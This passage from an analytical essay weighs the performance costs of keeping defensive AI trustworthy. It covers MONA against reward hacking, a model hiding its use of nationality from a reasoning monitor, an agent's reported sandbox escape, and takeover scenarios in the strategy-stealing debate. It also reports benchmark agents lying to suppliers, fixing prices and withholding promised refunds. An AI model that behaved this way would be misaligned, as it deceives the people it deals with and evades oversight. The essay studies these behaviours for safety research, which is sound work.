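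Filtered models can still use the removed knowledge when someone supplies it, and they did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest that a company hosting a filtered model could connect it to a database of the removed knowledge for trusted users only. A biodefence team would then lose some time on searches. Because the model would have to look this knowledge up, it might also miss connections that nobody thought to search for.

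Filtering withstood further training better than earlier safeguards did. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on the missing subject, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training. A criminal who downloads a filtered model therefore has to find good text and retrain the model on it at length, or supply the right documents with each question. None of the safeguards withstood both methods used together. A criminal can also download an unfiltered model instead. If an equally capable one is available, filtering does little to stop criminals and may still hinder defenders who use the filtered model.

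These models were small and weaker than others of their size, and the researchers tested their knowledge mostly with multiple-choice questions. The filter also removed much harmless text, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that this may have effects standard tests miss.

Filtering looks less promising for cyber defence. O'Brien and colleagues think it works for precise facts that appear in only a small part of the training text. Attacking software depends largely on understanding software, which a model learns from the same code it learns to program from. A developer who removed enough of this code to prevent attacks would probably also make the model worse at finding and repairing flaws. This is an inference, since the experiment covered only biology.

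### Rewarding steps instead of outcomes

Developers can also restrict what a model gets rewarded for. Reinforcement learning often rewards only the result, so a model can learn to reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In process supervision, people or programs also mark each step of the reasoning. Lightman and colleagues studied this for mathematics in 2023 and claimed that it had a negative alignment tax, meaning that it improved performance. This is plausible, because the marks show the model where it went wrong. But a step in a security investigation may make sense only later, so it may be harder to mark than a step in a proof, which people can usually check right away.

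Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a stricter approach at Google DeepMind. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend, and in particular hacks that take several steps to set up. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to choose each action so as to maximise

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the present step, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for later steps, and γ is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces everything after r₁ with a single term:

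r₁ + a

Here a is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing how the action turns out. Training then doesn't reward the model for setting up a trick that succeeds later, unless the first step already looks good to the overseer.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned credit for correct tests, but no extra credit for thorough ones. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct tests that were very easy to pass. Its training scores were high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA and the same rewards, the model scored lower in training, but its programs did better on the good tests. The alignment tax was therefore positive when measured by training score but negative when measured by the quality of the programs.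 The experiment was artificial, though. Each task had only two steps, and the researchers had told the model to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

MONA does reduce performance where the measured score is reliable. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought it was a blunder and later saw that it was brilliant. An overseer probably wouldn't have approved it in advance, so a model trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it. An attacker who trains a model on outcomes may find strategies like this that the defender's model misses. The defender may get some of them later, because overseers can approve a strategy once they have seen it work and understood it.

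The performance lost to oversight also depends on how accurate the overseer is. In a third experiment, a simple program had to push a block across a grid into a hole watched by a camera. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the program needed to plan further ahead to perform well, which also made it more likely to cheat by blocking the camera. A developer with expert overseers should therefore lose less performance than one whose overseers often misjudge a step.

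Good overseers are expensive, but requiring their approval during training needn't slow the finished model. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a developer could commission a whole research project to judge one step. That adds to the development tax and may delay release, but the defender doesn't have to wait for it during an attack.

In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because the risks were still limited and developers could watch for reward hacking and correct it. They expected this monitoring and correction to stop working as models became more capable. So defenders may not face this alignment tax yet, but may have to accept it when the strongest models are hardest to check.

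### Keeping the reasoning readable

Overseers can read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but developers who want to keep it readable have to be careful about what training rewards. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in their other experiment with a language model. The model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

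The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing. Changing only the nationality on the applications made its score drop sharply, which showed that it was still using that information. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without it. The difference between the two scores is a performance tax, but here the developer would want to accept it, because the extra points came from forbidden information.

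Penalising bad reasoning can teach a model to hide it, and rewarding outcomes can apparently do the same without that penalty. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model earned points for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information. Developers may therefore have to limit outcome rewards to keep reasoning readable, even though those rewards can make a model much stronger.

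Trustworthy defensive systems may also have to forgo more efficient ways of thinking, such as reasoning in a private shorthand or doing more of the calculation inside the network without writing anything down. If reasoning in plain language takes 30% more computing power, the lag formula gives a delay of about two months at 4.6-fold growth. The 30% is invented, and the lag would be longer for any problem that a model can solve without words but not with them.

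One person would also need about 567 hours to read the reasoning behind 17,000 actions at two minutes each, so another model would have to read most of it and pass the suspicious parts to a person.

### Agreed limits on capability

A developer can apply all these restrictions alone, but some people in the industry now want developers to limit capability together. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) reports that this idea was much discussed in October 2026 at The Curve, a conference for AI executives, officials and non-profit leaders. Newton thinks the Hugging Face attack was one reason for the discussion.

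In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman also believe that developers must keep building smarter systems, partly because AI helps defend against cyberattacks, but the limits would hold back that defensive AI too.

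Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox (a closed environment), "at a real competitive cost". If rivals keep working during such a pause, the paused company falls up to a month behind for each month it lasts. Constantin adds that Altman and Brockman's proposal doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify a penalty for breaking the rules.

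OpenAI suggests perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text, as a measure of capability. A perplexity of ten means that the model is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it had to choose among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already published the company's own scores. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki accepts that this shows competitors more clearly how capable OpenAI's models are. But if rivals published their scores too, a careful company could better judge how much of its lead it can give up to do safety work.

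Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan calls perplexity an excellent research tool, but thinks a complete scheme would need to mitigate its drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Perplexity describes only the base model, before reinforcement learning teaches it to write code or solve science problems, so a developer that had reached the limit could keep improving those skills.

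Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much difference this makes using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The analysis separated the effects of perplexity and release date on Epoch AI's capability index. At a fixed perplexity, models gained 6.9 points a year. This was 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%).

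On that estimate, a cap on perplexity imposes a large, compounding alignment tax. The table shows how far a capped developer would fall behind a rival that started at the same level and ignored the cap.

| Capped developer's speed compared with the rival's | Lag after one year | Lag after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 months | 9 months |
| 52% | 6 months | 17 months |
| 35% | 8 months | 23 months |
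| 0% (a cap on all progress) | 12 months | 36 months |

The lag grows for as long as the cap holds and the rival keeps improving, so it has no fixed limit. If the cap ends after a year and both then advance at the same speed, the capped developer stays about six months behind.

Ivanov doubts whether the result will transfer to the best closed models, especially if a perplexity cap leaves later training as the only way to improve. Developers would then put more effort into later training, and might progress at more than 52% of the speed they would reach without a cap. Ivanov therefore assumes a cap would at most halve the speed of progress, and thinks even that might be a reasonable slowdown.

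A cap would slow criminals only if it also bound the developers of the open-weight models they use. But even if every developer accepted it, defenders would lose some or all of their lead, because the leading developer would reach the limit first and slow down while the others kept their old speed until they reached it too. If the cap stopped all progress, the best open-weight model would catch up in about 6–7 months, the length of its lag in cyber capabilities. If the leader still improved at 52% of its old speed, its lead in index points would shrink by roughly half. In return, defenders wouldn't face an opponent far above the limit, including a misaligned model that a capped developer might otherwise have built.

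## Do limits on conduct cost more against an opponent who has none?

Most of the alignment taxes discussed so far come from building and supervising a system. Limits on conduct would remain even if developers could eliminate those taxes. A trustworthy AI won't blackmail anyone or break into a stranger's computer, but its opponent may do both. Optimists answer that this matters little as long as the side with the trustworthy AI has far more resources.

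### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano set out the optimistic case in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019). In his example, unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, had argued that people could divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, by symmetry all 100 parties should expect equal shares, which leaves people with 99% in total.

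This works only if people can match whatever the AI does. The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence. The influence has to be flexible, meaning that people can decide later what to use it for, because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips doesn't have this uncertainty.

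The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra move never hurts, so if the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy. Both would then win, which is impossible. Christiano's aligned AI likewise only has to be able to find a plan as good as its opponent's. It doesn't need to watch the opponent, just as the first player in the proof doesn't copy anyone's moves. This seems plausible for most ways of gathering resources, because an aligned AI can do exactly what the unaligned one would do and direct the proceeds elsewhere.

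People who hold a large majority of resources can stay ahead despite a very large alignment tax. If they have R times the resources of their opponent and need k times as much for each result, they can achieve R/k times as many results. With 99 times the resources and a 1,000% tax, which means each result takes eleven times as much, they can still achieve nine times as many results.

| People's share of resources | Share of results with a 100% tax | Share of results with a 1,000% tax | Tax that makes the sides equal |
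|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 90% | 9,800% |
| 95% | 90% | 63% | 1,800% |
| 90% | 82% | 45% | 800% |
| 75% | 60% | 21% | 200% |
| 50% | 33% | 8% | 0% |

The table assumes that spending more buys more of what the task needs, which is often false. A hundred people who each lose to a chess program will still lose if they vote on the moves. A thousand copies of a model that can't recognise a new kind of attack will all miss it. Extra copies also can't shorten a job whose steps must be done in sequence. If an intruder needs four hours to copy a database and tracing the intruder takes six, the intruder will finish first no matter how many copies of the model the defender runs.

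Resources also have to be available where the attack happens. Even if people hold 99% of the world's computing power, a small water company under attack has only what it can buy or borrow that day.

A defence can fail even if the assumption is true, because the assumption is about shares of long-run influence. People could keep 99% of that influence after an attack that killed thousands of them.

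Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, thought that people who had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and weren't fighting each other would probably keep at least that share. But he was unsure how the world would get there. He worried mostly about people deploying AI without having solved alignment, in which case he would expect the unaligned systems to get the majority of resources. In a reader poll attached to the post, 23 people gave a probability that the assumption is close enough to the truth to act on. The median was 28%, and four answered above 50%. The group was small and self-selected, but its guesses suggest that the assumption is a minority view even among people who find it useful to discuss.

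### Where Christiano thought it could fail

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. He considers failure to align AI the most important, because people who can build smart AI but not aligned AI can't use it to gain influence for themselves. Several of the others would hurt people even if there were no alignment tax, because people care about things that their opponent doesn't.

Humans are physically fragile, so an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips can threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people depend on. People can't make the same threat against the AI, although machines depend on complex infrastructure that may be just as fragile. As a last resort, people could go into some kind of storage until the danger passed. Christiano thought this was workable but would be very unpopular and almost certainly unnecessary.

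**Persuasion.** If an AI does whatever its user wants, an opponent can redirect it by changing what the user wants. Christiano saw this as an extra weakness if people are very easy to manipulate and still insist on talking to each other. For example, a criminal who can't get past a company's defensive AI might instead phone the administrator who gives it orders. Cutting off all contact would prevent this, but most people and nearly all businesses would find that too great a sacrifice.

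Reckless people, who worry less about wiping out humanity, can take shortcuts that others won't. Christiano thought this advantage was minor because it seems much easier to cause extinction deliberately than by accident. Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, replied that some people do want everyone dead, for instance to end suffering, and could build AI to do it. Christiano agreed that such people have an advantage. But his argument for not worrying about recklessness applies only to extinction. A company that skips safety tests can gain several months without risking extinction, and those months can matter a great deal to a rival.

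**Bargaining by threat.** Taylor's argument assumes that whatever one side loses, the other gains. But an opponent can also threaten to destroy things, and the side that cares less about them has an advantage. A hospital shut down by ransomware may have a hundred times the criminal's money, but it has to protect its patients. Lukas Finnveden, who grouped the failures Christiano described, noted that such threats would have unpredictable outcomes. Christiano expected groups with different aims to approach efficient deals eventually, because any other outcome could be changed in a way that everyone would prefer. He added that this isn't obvious, since bargaining can fail.

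**Scruples about means.** People also care about how they get resources, and Christiano conceded that an agent without such scruples could gain an advantage. If the scruples are strong, the assumption probably fails, unless the majority can agree to suppress anyone who lacks them. Wei Dai suggested an extreme case in which an AI chooses a strategy that causes enormous suffering because people would refuse to copy it. Christiano wasn't sure this was possible.

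He was less worried about people spending less on the long term than an AI would. He argued that this gives the AI a one-time advantage but leaves the basic dynamics unchanged. If people devote only a tenth of their resources to the long term and the AI devotes everything, a lead of 99 to 1 shrinks to about 10 to 1 and stays there.

A scruple that slows the growth of people's resources is more dangerous than one that only reduces how much they have, because its effect compounds. An opponent that starts with 1% of all resources, against people's 99%, catches up in 57 years if its resources grow by 30% a year and people's grow by 20%. If its resources triple each year and people's double, it catches up in just over 11 years. The case for optimism therefore depends heavily on which kind of reduction scruples cause.

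### Wei Dai's objection

In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai argued that there is a more fundamental problem than any on the list. Christiano wants AI to be corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it or shut it down. But an AI that defers to people's judgement will act on their mistakes. An unaligned AI that plans for itself won't, and it can also exploit those mistakes.

Wei Dai gives the example of a person playing chess against a superhuman AI, with another AI as an assistant. The player can see that the opponent is taking better positions, but this doesn't help unless the player lets the assistant choose every move with the sole aim of winning. If the assistant follows the player's own ideas about how to win, it loses. Wei Dai also worried that an AI working from people's short-term wishes couldn't match cryptic strategies, because these are long-term plans that people can't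 observe or understand.

Christiano's main answer was that users would give the AI broader goals than "start a car company". A user would ask for something like money and continued control of the company that earns it, or just influence that can serve many purposes later. The AI would then search for a plan as skillfully as an unaligned AI would. If the user expected the resources others were gathering to be more useful, the AI would serve the user better by gathering those instead.

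He also explained that by "preferences" he meant preferences on reflection, roughly what a person would want after thinking it through well. A chess player who thought it through would want to win, and would prefer that the assistant ignore bad ideas about how to do so.

Wei Dai suspected that this answer let Christiano use narrow preferences when arguing that the AI is safe and much broader ones when arguing that it can compete. The AI might also resist being switched off if it concludes, rightly or wrongly, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running. Christiano accepted that developers may want to enforce corrigibility as a protection against error, even where people wouldn't prefer it on reflection.

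That concession seems right, but it brings back some of the disadvantage. Nobody can yet check an AI's estimate of what people would want on reflection, so a developer today has to build systems that obey their actual users, which an opponent doesn't have to do.

How much this limits the AI depends on what people require before they approve a plan. If they must understand the reasons for it themselves, the AI can never use a strategy beyond human understanding. MONA has the same difficulty with Move 37, because an overseer who can't see why a move is good won't reward it. The AI can use far more strategies if people only need a reliable way to evaluate the plan, perhaps with other AIs explaining and checking the details. The chess example is unusually harsh, because every move counts and the opponent is already superhuman. In much defensive work, people can set the goal and a few prohibitions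 and leave the AI to choose the steps.

### Can good values compete?

In a talk in San Francisco in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values would still be at a disadvantage after people had solved alignment. He distinguishes the ordinary alignment tax, which comes from the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue what people want, from a tax that comes from the values themselves. An AI that perfectly follows a rule against lying still loses whatever it could have gained by lying, and better alignment research won't change that.

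Carlsmith also thinks people often confuse this problem with races that leave everyone worse off. In an arms race, both sides would rather build fewer weapons and spend the money on something else. They may struggle to trust each other, but each has a reason to look for a deal. Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will make many such deals possible, but a deal can't help if one side wants what the deal would forbid.

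His main example is a "locust-like" value system, whose holders want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. If burning up a galaxy got a civilisation to the next one 1% faster, locusts would burn it and move on. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy would refuse, including an AI that wanted to make paperclips from it. The other side also can't bargain with locusts to slow down, because it has nothing to offer that they want.

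Whether locusts would win depends on facts nobody knows, such as whether a civilisation in space can defend itself with few resources. One reader of the talk thought there was about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in space, and so expected unchecked locusts to destroy only about 20% of the future's value.

Carlsmith's other examples are closer to present-day conflicts. The most competitive strategy might involve exploitation or tyranny, which a good agent would reject as wrong in themselves. Agents that don't stop to reflect may gain an advantage even when they are making a mistake by their own standards. Agents that don't care whether their successors share their values also avoid the considerable effort that careful agents must put into checking.

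Free societies have competed very well over the past century, which may be evidence that scruples are only a small disadvantage. Carlsmith thinks a hundred years is too small a sample of possible political strategies. That is fair, but he has no data showing that ruthlessness is an advantage either, and scruples can help too, since people prefer to trade with someone who keeps promises. His conclusion that the strategy-stealing assumption "may well be false in important ways" is therefore a judgement. Experiments with competing agents are a better guide to how much an unscrupulous system gains in practice.

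If some values have a built-in advantage, the usual remedy is to stop agents with those values from arising or growing too strong, as in Christiano's suggestion that a majority might suppress the unscrupulous. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably need a good deal of such control, but it alarms him because whoever has the power to prevent dangerous competitors can also use it to prevent harmless ones. For a defender, the remedy works best early, because a majority with 99% of resources can enforce a rule that it could not enforce with 60%.

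### What the law forbids a defender to do

The clearest limits on a defender's conduct are legal. Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) argue in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* that these limits create a fundamental asymmetry. A defensive AI that follows its operators' intent works for people and companies that must obey the law or face liability. An attacking AI can copy itself onto any server it breaks into, manipulate people, and hire helpers with stolen money.

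The limits vary with who operates the defensive AI.

| Operator | What the AI can do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Protect its clients' systems | Few legal options beyond the clients' own servers |
| Police | Stop people and systems that break the law | Can act only after a crime, and only on its own territory |
| Army | Act against targets in other countries | The law of war, the risk of starting one, and usually no action against its own citizens |
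| Security service | Run secret operations at home and abroad | Discovery can lead to escalation |
| An AI acting as the government | Anything the constitution allows | May need a democratic mandate of its own |

An attacker could exploit the gaps between these operators, for instance by working from a country whose police won't cooperate. If an AI could gain power by manipulation without breaking a law, the police would have no grounds to stop it.

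But lawful defenders also have advantages that an outlaw lacks. Otto and SammyDMartin mention money, staff, communication channels, public credibility and cooperation from the authorities. A bank under attack can ask its internet provider to block the traffic and ask a court to seize the web addresses the attacker uses. It can also warn other banks, which will probably believe it. An attacker lacks most of these advantages and also has to hide.

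Most defensive work also takes place on the defender's own machines, where the law allows almost everything a defender would want to do. A hospital can legally repair its software, replace stolen passwords or disconnect an infected computer. The law mainly restricts pursuit, such as deleting stolen files from the thief's server or shutting down the machines that control an attack. A defender who can only block attacks has to keep blocking them for as long as the attacker keeps trying.

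Governments can change the rules. American law has historically barred companies from "hacking back" at their attackers, according to Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026). On 12 August 2026, President Donald Trump signed the memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026) to create a programme in which vetted American companies attack foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. The companies could enter the groups' systems without the owners' permission to spy, disrupt or destroy.

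The memorandum attaches many conditions:

- The programme's two directors, one from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security, must review every operation and approve it in writing before it starts.
- The directors can't approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to count as a use of force under international law.
- A company must stop at once and report the error if it finds that it has hit an American's computer, or any system located in the United States, outside the terms of its approval.
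- The government can require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract.
- Targets can't be part of a foreign government or wholly under its direction, though the programme assumes that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise.

These conditions are sensible, but they cause delays. Hugging Face shut out its intruder after two days, and two departments might need longer than that to approve a single counterattack. The programme therefore suits a campaign against a known gang better than an emergency. The memorandum calls for streamlining the programme with automation where appropriate, but the directors still have to approve each operation themselves. Criminals could also exploit the stop rule by routing attacks through hijacked American computers, so a company following the trail would have to keep stopping.

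DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that officials were still laying the groundwork for the programme in mid-October and had not settled how to pay companies or protect them legally. CSIS, a Washington think tank, judged in *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* that the memorandum lacked details that would decide whether it works.

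Looser rules would reduce the legal tax further, but they would also weaken the protection that legal limits give everyone else, including other defenders. A company that strikes back at the wrong server harms an innocent owner, and a strike on the right one may still provoke a foreign state. An AI that acts in seconds could make many such mistakes before anyone noticed.

### When small losses multiply

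Otto and SammyDMartin also propose a "single domain theorem", which says that the entire defence fails if an attacker can win in one domain, such as hacking or biological weapons, and winning there is enough to take over. This is true almost by definition. How much it matters depends on how many such domains there are and how reliable the defence is in each.

Pessimists about the alignment tax similarly argue that even a tiny tax becomes large when a defender has to succeed many times. If a defender must hold n independent points and holds each with probability p, the chance of holding all of them is p to the power n.

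| Points to hold | 99% reliable at each | 98% reliable at each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.1% | 90.4% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 36.4% |
| 200 | 13.4% | 1.8% |

With 50 points to defend, a fall in the success rate at each from 99% to 98% cuts the chance of a perfect defence by 24 percentage points. The fall is small as a share of successes, but it doubles the failures from one in 100 to two in 100. A fall from 80% to 79% would increase failures by only a twentieth. A very reliable defender should therefore measure its alignment tax by the extra failures the tax causes.

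This structure applies when any one failure loses everything. For example, 50 servers might each give access to the same customer database, so a single break-in exposes every customer. Or 50 companies might sell custom DNA, and a would-be bioterrorist needs only one that doesn't check orders.

It doesn't apply when each failure does its own separate damage. If the 50 points are 50 clinics with separate records, doubling the failure rate raises the expected number of breaches from 0.5 to 1. The expected harm also doubles, which is serious but only proportional to the rise in the failure rate.

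Layered defences help the defender because an attack has to get past every layer. An intruder may have to get past an email filter, steal a password, gain an administrator's rights, find the database and copy it without setting off an alarm. If each of five layers independently stops half of the attacks that reach it, 3.1% of attacks succeed (0.5⁵). If an alignment tax reduces the share each layer stops from 50% to 45%, 5.0% succeed (0.55⁵).

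The attacker's success rate therefore rises by 61%, though from a low level. The defender can more than make up for this by adding a sixth layer as good as each of the weakened five, which lowers the rate to 2.8%. When the defender has 50 points to protect, the equivalent repair is to halve the failure rate at every one, which usually costs much more.

But attackers can try again. With 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 47% against the original five layers and 64% against the weakened ones. Attempts are rarely fully independent, because each one gives the defender another chance to notice and respond.

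Most organisations have many entrances, each with several layers of defence behind it. If a capable attacker makes one attempt at each of 50 entrances with five layers apiece, the chance that every entrance holds is 20% with the layers at their original strength and 8% at the reduced strength. An attacker who can retry and choose where to attack can undo much of the protection that layers provide.

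### Shared weaknesses and shared repairs

All these calculations assume that failures are independent, but with AI they often won't be. Defenders tend to use the same few models, and copies of one model have the same blind spots.

When a defender has many points to protect, a shared weakness makes it more likely that all of them hold. In the extreme case, 50 servers run identical software with identical protection, and an attack works on all of them or on none. The chance that all 50 hold is then 99%, or 98% with the tax, compared with 60.5% and 36.4% if the servers fail independently. But the expected number of breaches is the same, because the rare successful attack takes down all 50 at once. A hospital network might well prefer one breach every year to 50 on the same day.

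When a defender uses several layers, a weakness they share only does harm. If five layers all rely on one model and fail together, an attack that gets past the first gets past the rest, so attacks succeed 50% of the time instead of the 3.1% expected if the layers were independent. Suppose instead that one attack in ten exploits a weakness common to every layer, and the other nine face five independent layers. Attacks then succeed 12.8% of the time, and the tax raises this only to 14.5%. In this example the defender would gain far more by removing the common weakness than by removing the tax. To do that, it could use models from different developers, or make one layer something other than an AI, such as a backup that nobody can reach over the network.

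Shared repairs help with both structures. An attacker might have a new method that works on 2% of organisations, and try it on 50 a day until it has tried 1,000. If the victims tell nobody, it breaks into about 20. If defenders identify the method and protect everyone within two days, the attacker reaches only 100 organisations and breaks into about two. If legal checks and approvals double the response time to four days, it breaks into about four. The limits on conduct double the losses, but the defenders are still far better off than if each had to discover the attack alone. Working lawfully also makes repairs easier to share, because companies will install a repair from a source they trust.

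Sharing protects people only once they install the repairs, and a published repair can show attackers where to look, as in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment. A repair that protects everyone else may therefore expose an organisation that takes a month to update its software.

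## Do less scrupulous AI agents win competitive tests?

Theorists expect scruples to put an agent at a disadvantage, but experiments only partly support this. An agent can often win a single bargain or sale by lying, but the most ruthless agent doesn't consistently come first over a whole contest. Most of these contests also can't separate the effect of an agent's conduct from that of its skill.

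### Story games with a moral score

In 2023 Pan and colleagues introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text adventure games with more than half a million scenes. An agent reads a scene, chooses what the main character does next, and earns points for reaching the story's goals. Language models labelled the scenes for harm, so the researchers could compare an agent's points with how often it deceived people, hurt them or gained power over them.

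Pan and colleagues tested agents trained by reinforcement learning to collect points and agents built on language models such as GPT-4. They found some tension between earning points and behaving ethically. They then tried to improve the same agents by telling the language models to act morally and giving the trained agents an "artificial conscience". This was a separate model that checked each available choice for harm and lowered the agent's estimate of the choice's value if it looked harmful. A bigger penalty makes the agent behave better but rules out more ways of earning points. Pan and colleagues concluded that agents can be both competent and moral, and that developers could reduce a good deal of the harm without giving up most of the reward.

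This comparison comes close to measuring how much scruples alone reduce an agent's performance, because only the agent's conscience or instructions change. But the stories' writers decided whether betrayal pays off, and the scripted characters don't adapt to a player who turns out to be soft-hearted.

### Cicero

In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, so they can break any promise. Meta built an AI player for it, Cicero, and tried to make it largely honest. Cicero chose its moves first and then wrote messages that fitted them. Meta reported in 2022 that Cicero scored more than twice the human average over 40 games in an anonymous online league and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

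Cicero's honesty is disputed. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive AI systems, describes it breaking deals and telling outright lies despite Meta's efforts to make it honest. Playing as Austria, for example, it attacked Russia after agreeing not to. Writing messages that match the current plan doesn't prevent broken deals, because the plan can change after the other player has relied on the message.

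However, Cicero probably didn't win its games by lying. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, with over 200 hours of human play. Cicero consistently beat the people at a game famous for betrayal, but it did so through strategy and had difficulty with both deception and persuasion. Finding out whether a less honest Cicero would have ranked even higher would require testing a version without the honesty training.

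### Training models to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for an audience's approval in simulated settings by writing sales pitches, election messages or social media posts. They then compared the models' success and misconduct before and after the training.

| What the model competed for | Gain in success | Rise in misconduct |
|---|---|---|
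| Sales | 6.3% | Deceptive marketing, 14.0% |
| Votes | 4.9% | Disinformation, 22.3%; populist rhetoric, 12.5% |
| Social media engagement | 7.5% | Disinformation, 188.6%; promotion of harmful behaviour, 16.3% |

The models became more deceptive even when they were instructed to stay truthful. On social media, disinformation almost tripled while engagement rose by less than 10%. Competition can therefore make a model less honest even if nobody asks it to lie, and developers who train for results need to check for this.

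The figures are less informative about how many sales a seller loses by being honest, because the 6.3% gain includes any honest improvements from training, such as a clearer pitch. An honest seller would make about 6% fewer sales than a deceptive one if all of the gain came from deception, and about 3% fewer if half of it did. Researchers could measure the loss by training a second model for sales while penalising every false statement, then comparing its sales with the first model's.

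Small differences can still decide a contest with one winner. A candidate who increases a 49% share of the vote by a twentieth has more than 51% and wins. Small differences matter less where competitors can coexist, and a shop that sells a twentieth less than its rival usually stays open.

### A year of selling drinks and snacks

The most detailed recent results come from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. Its *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The model finds suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. It is told to maximise profit and that only its final bank balance counts. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

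Andon Labs also checks the models' emails, notes and reasoning for misconduct. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

In September 2026, three new models played four Arena games against each other. GPT-6 Sol won three games and finished with an average of $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for xAI's Grok 4.7. All three models lied to suppliers and none colluded, so these games don't compare an honest agent with a dishonest one. Grok 4.7 misbehaved in the most ways but had the lowest average.

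The solo runs allow a wider comparison. The conduct in the table comes from both solo and Arena games.

| Model | Average final balance, playing alone | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price-fixing in all six of its Arena games |
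| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers |

The two models with the cleanest records are at the top and bottom of the ranking. GPT-6 Astra's result shows that a model can do very well on this test without lying. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken Astra by mid-November with $16,484, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

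TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 made $8,017 earlier in the year, against $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then didn't pay, reasoning that every dollar mattered. TechRadar credits the win to this ruthlessness, but withheld refunds for chocolate bars can't account for a lead of about $2,500, and GPT-6 Astra later made almost twice as much as Opus 4.6 without lying.

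Honest models have also won in competition. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in Vending-Bench Arena in April 2026 with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). This description comes from Sam Altman, whose company made GPT-5.5. The win is still striking because Opus 4.7 makes about 45% more than GPT-5.5 when each plays alone.

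### Does a change in conduct explain a change in earnings?

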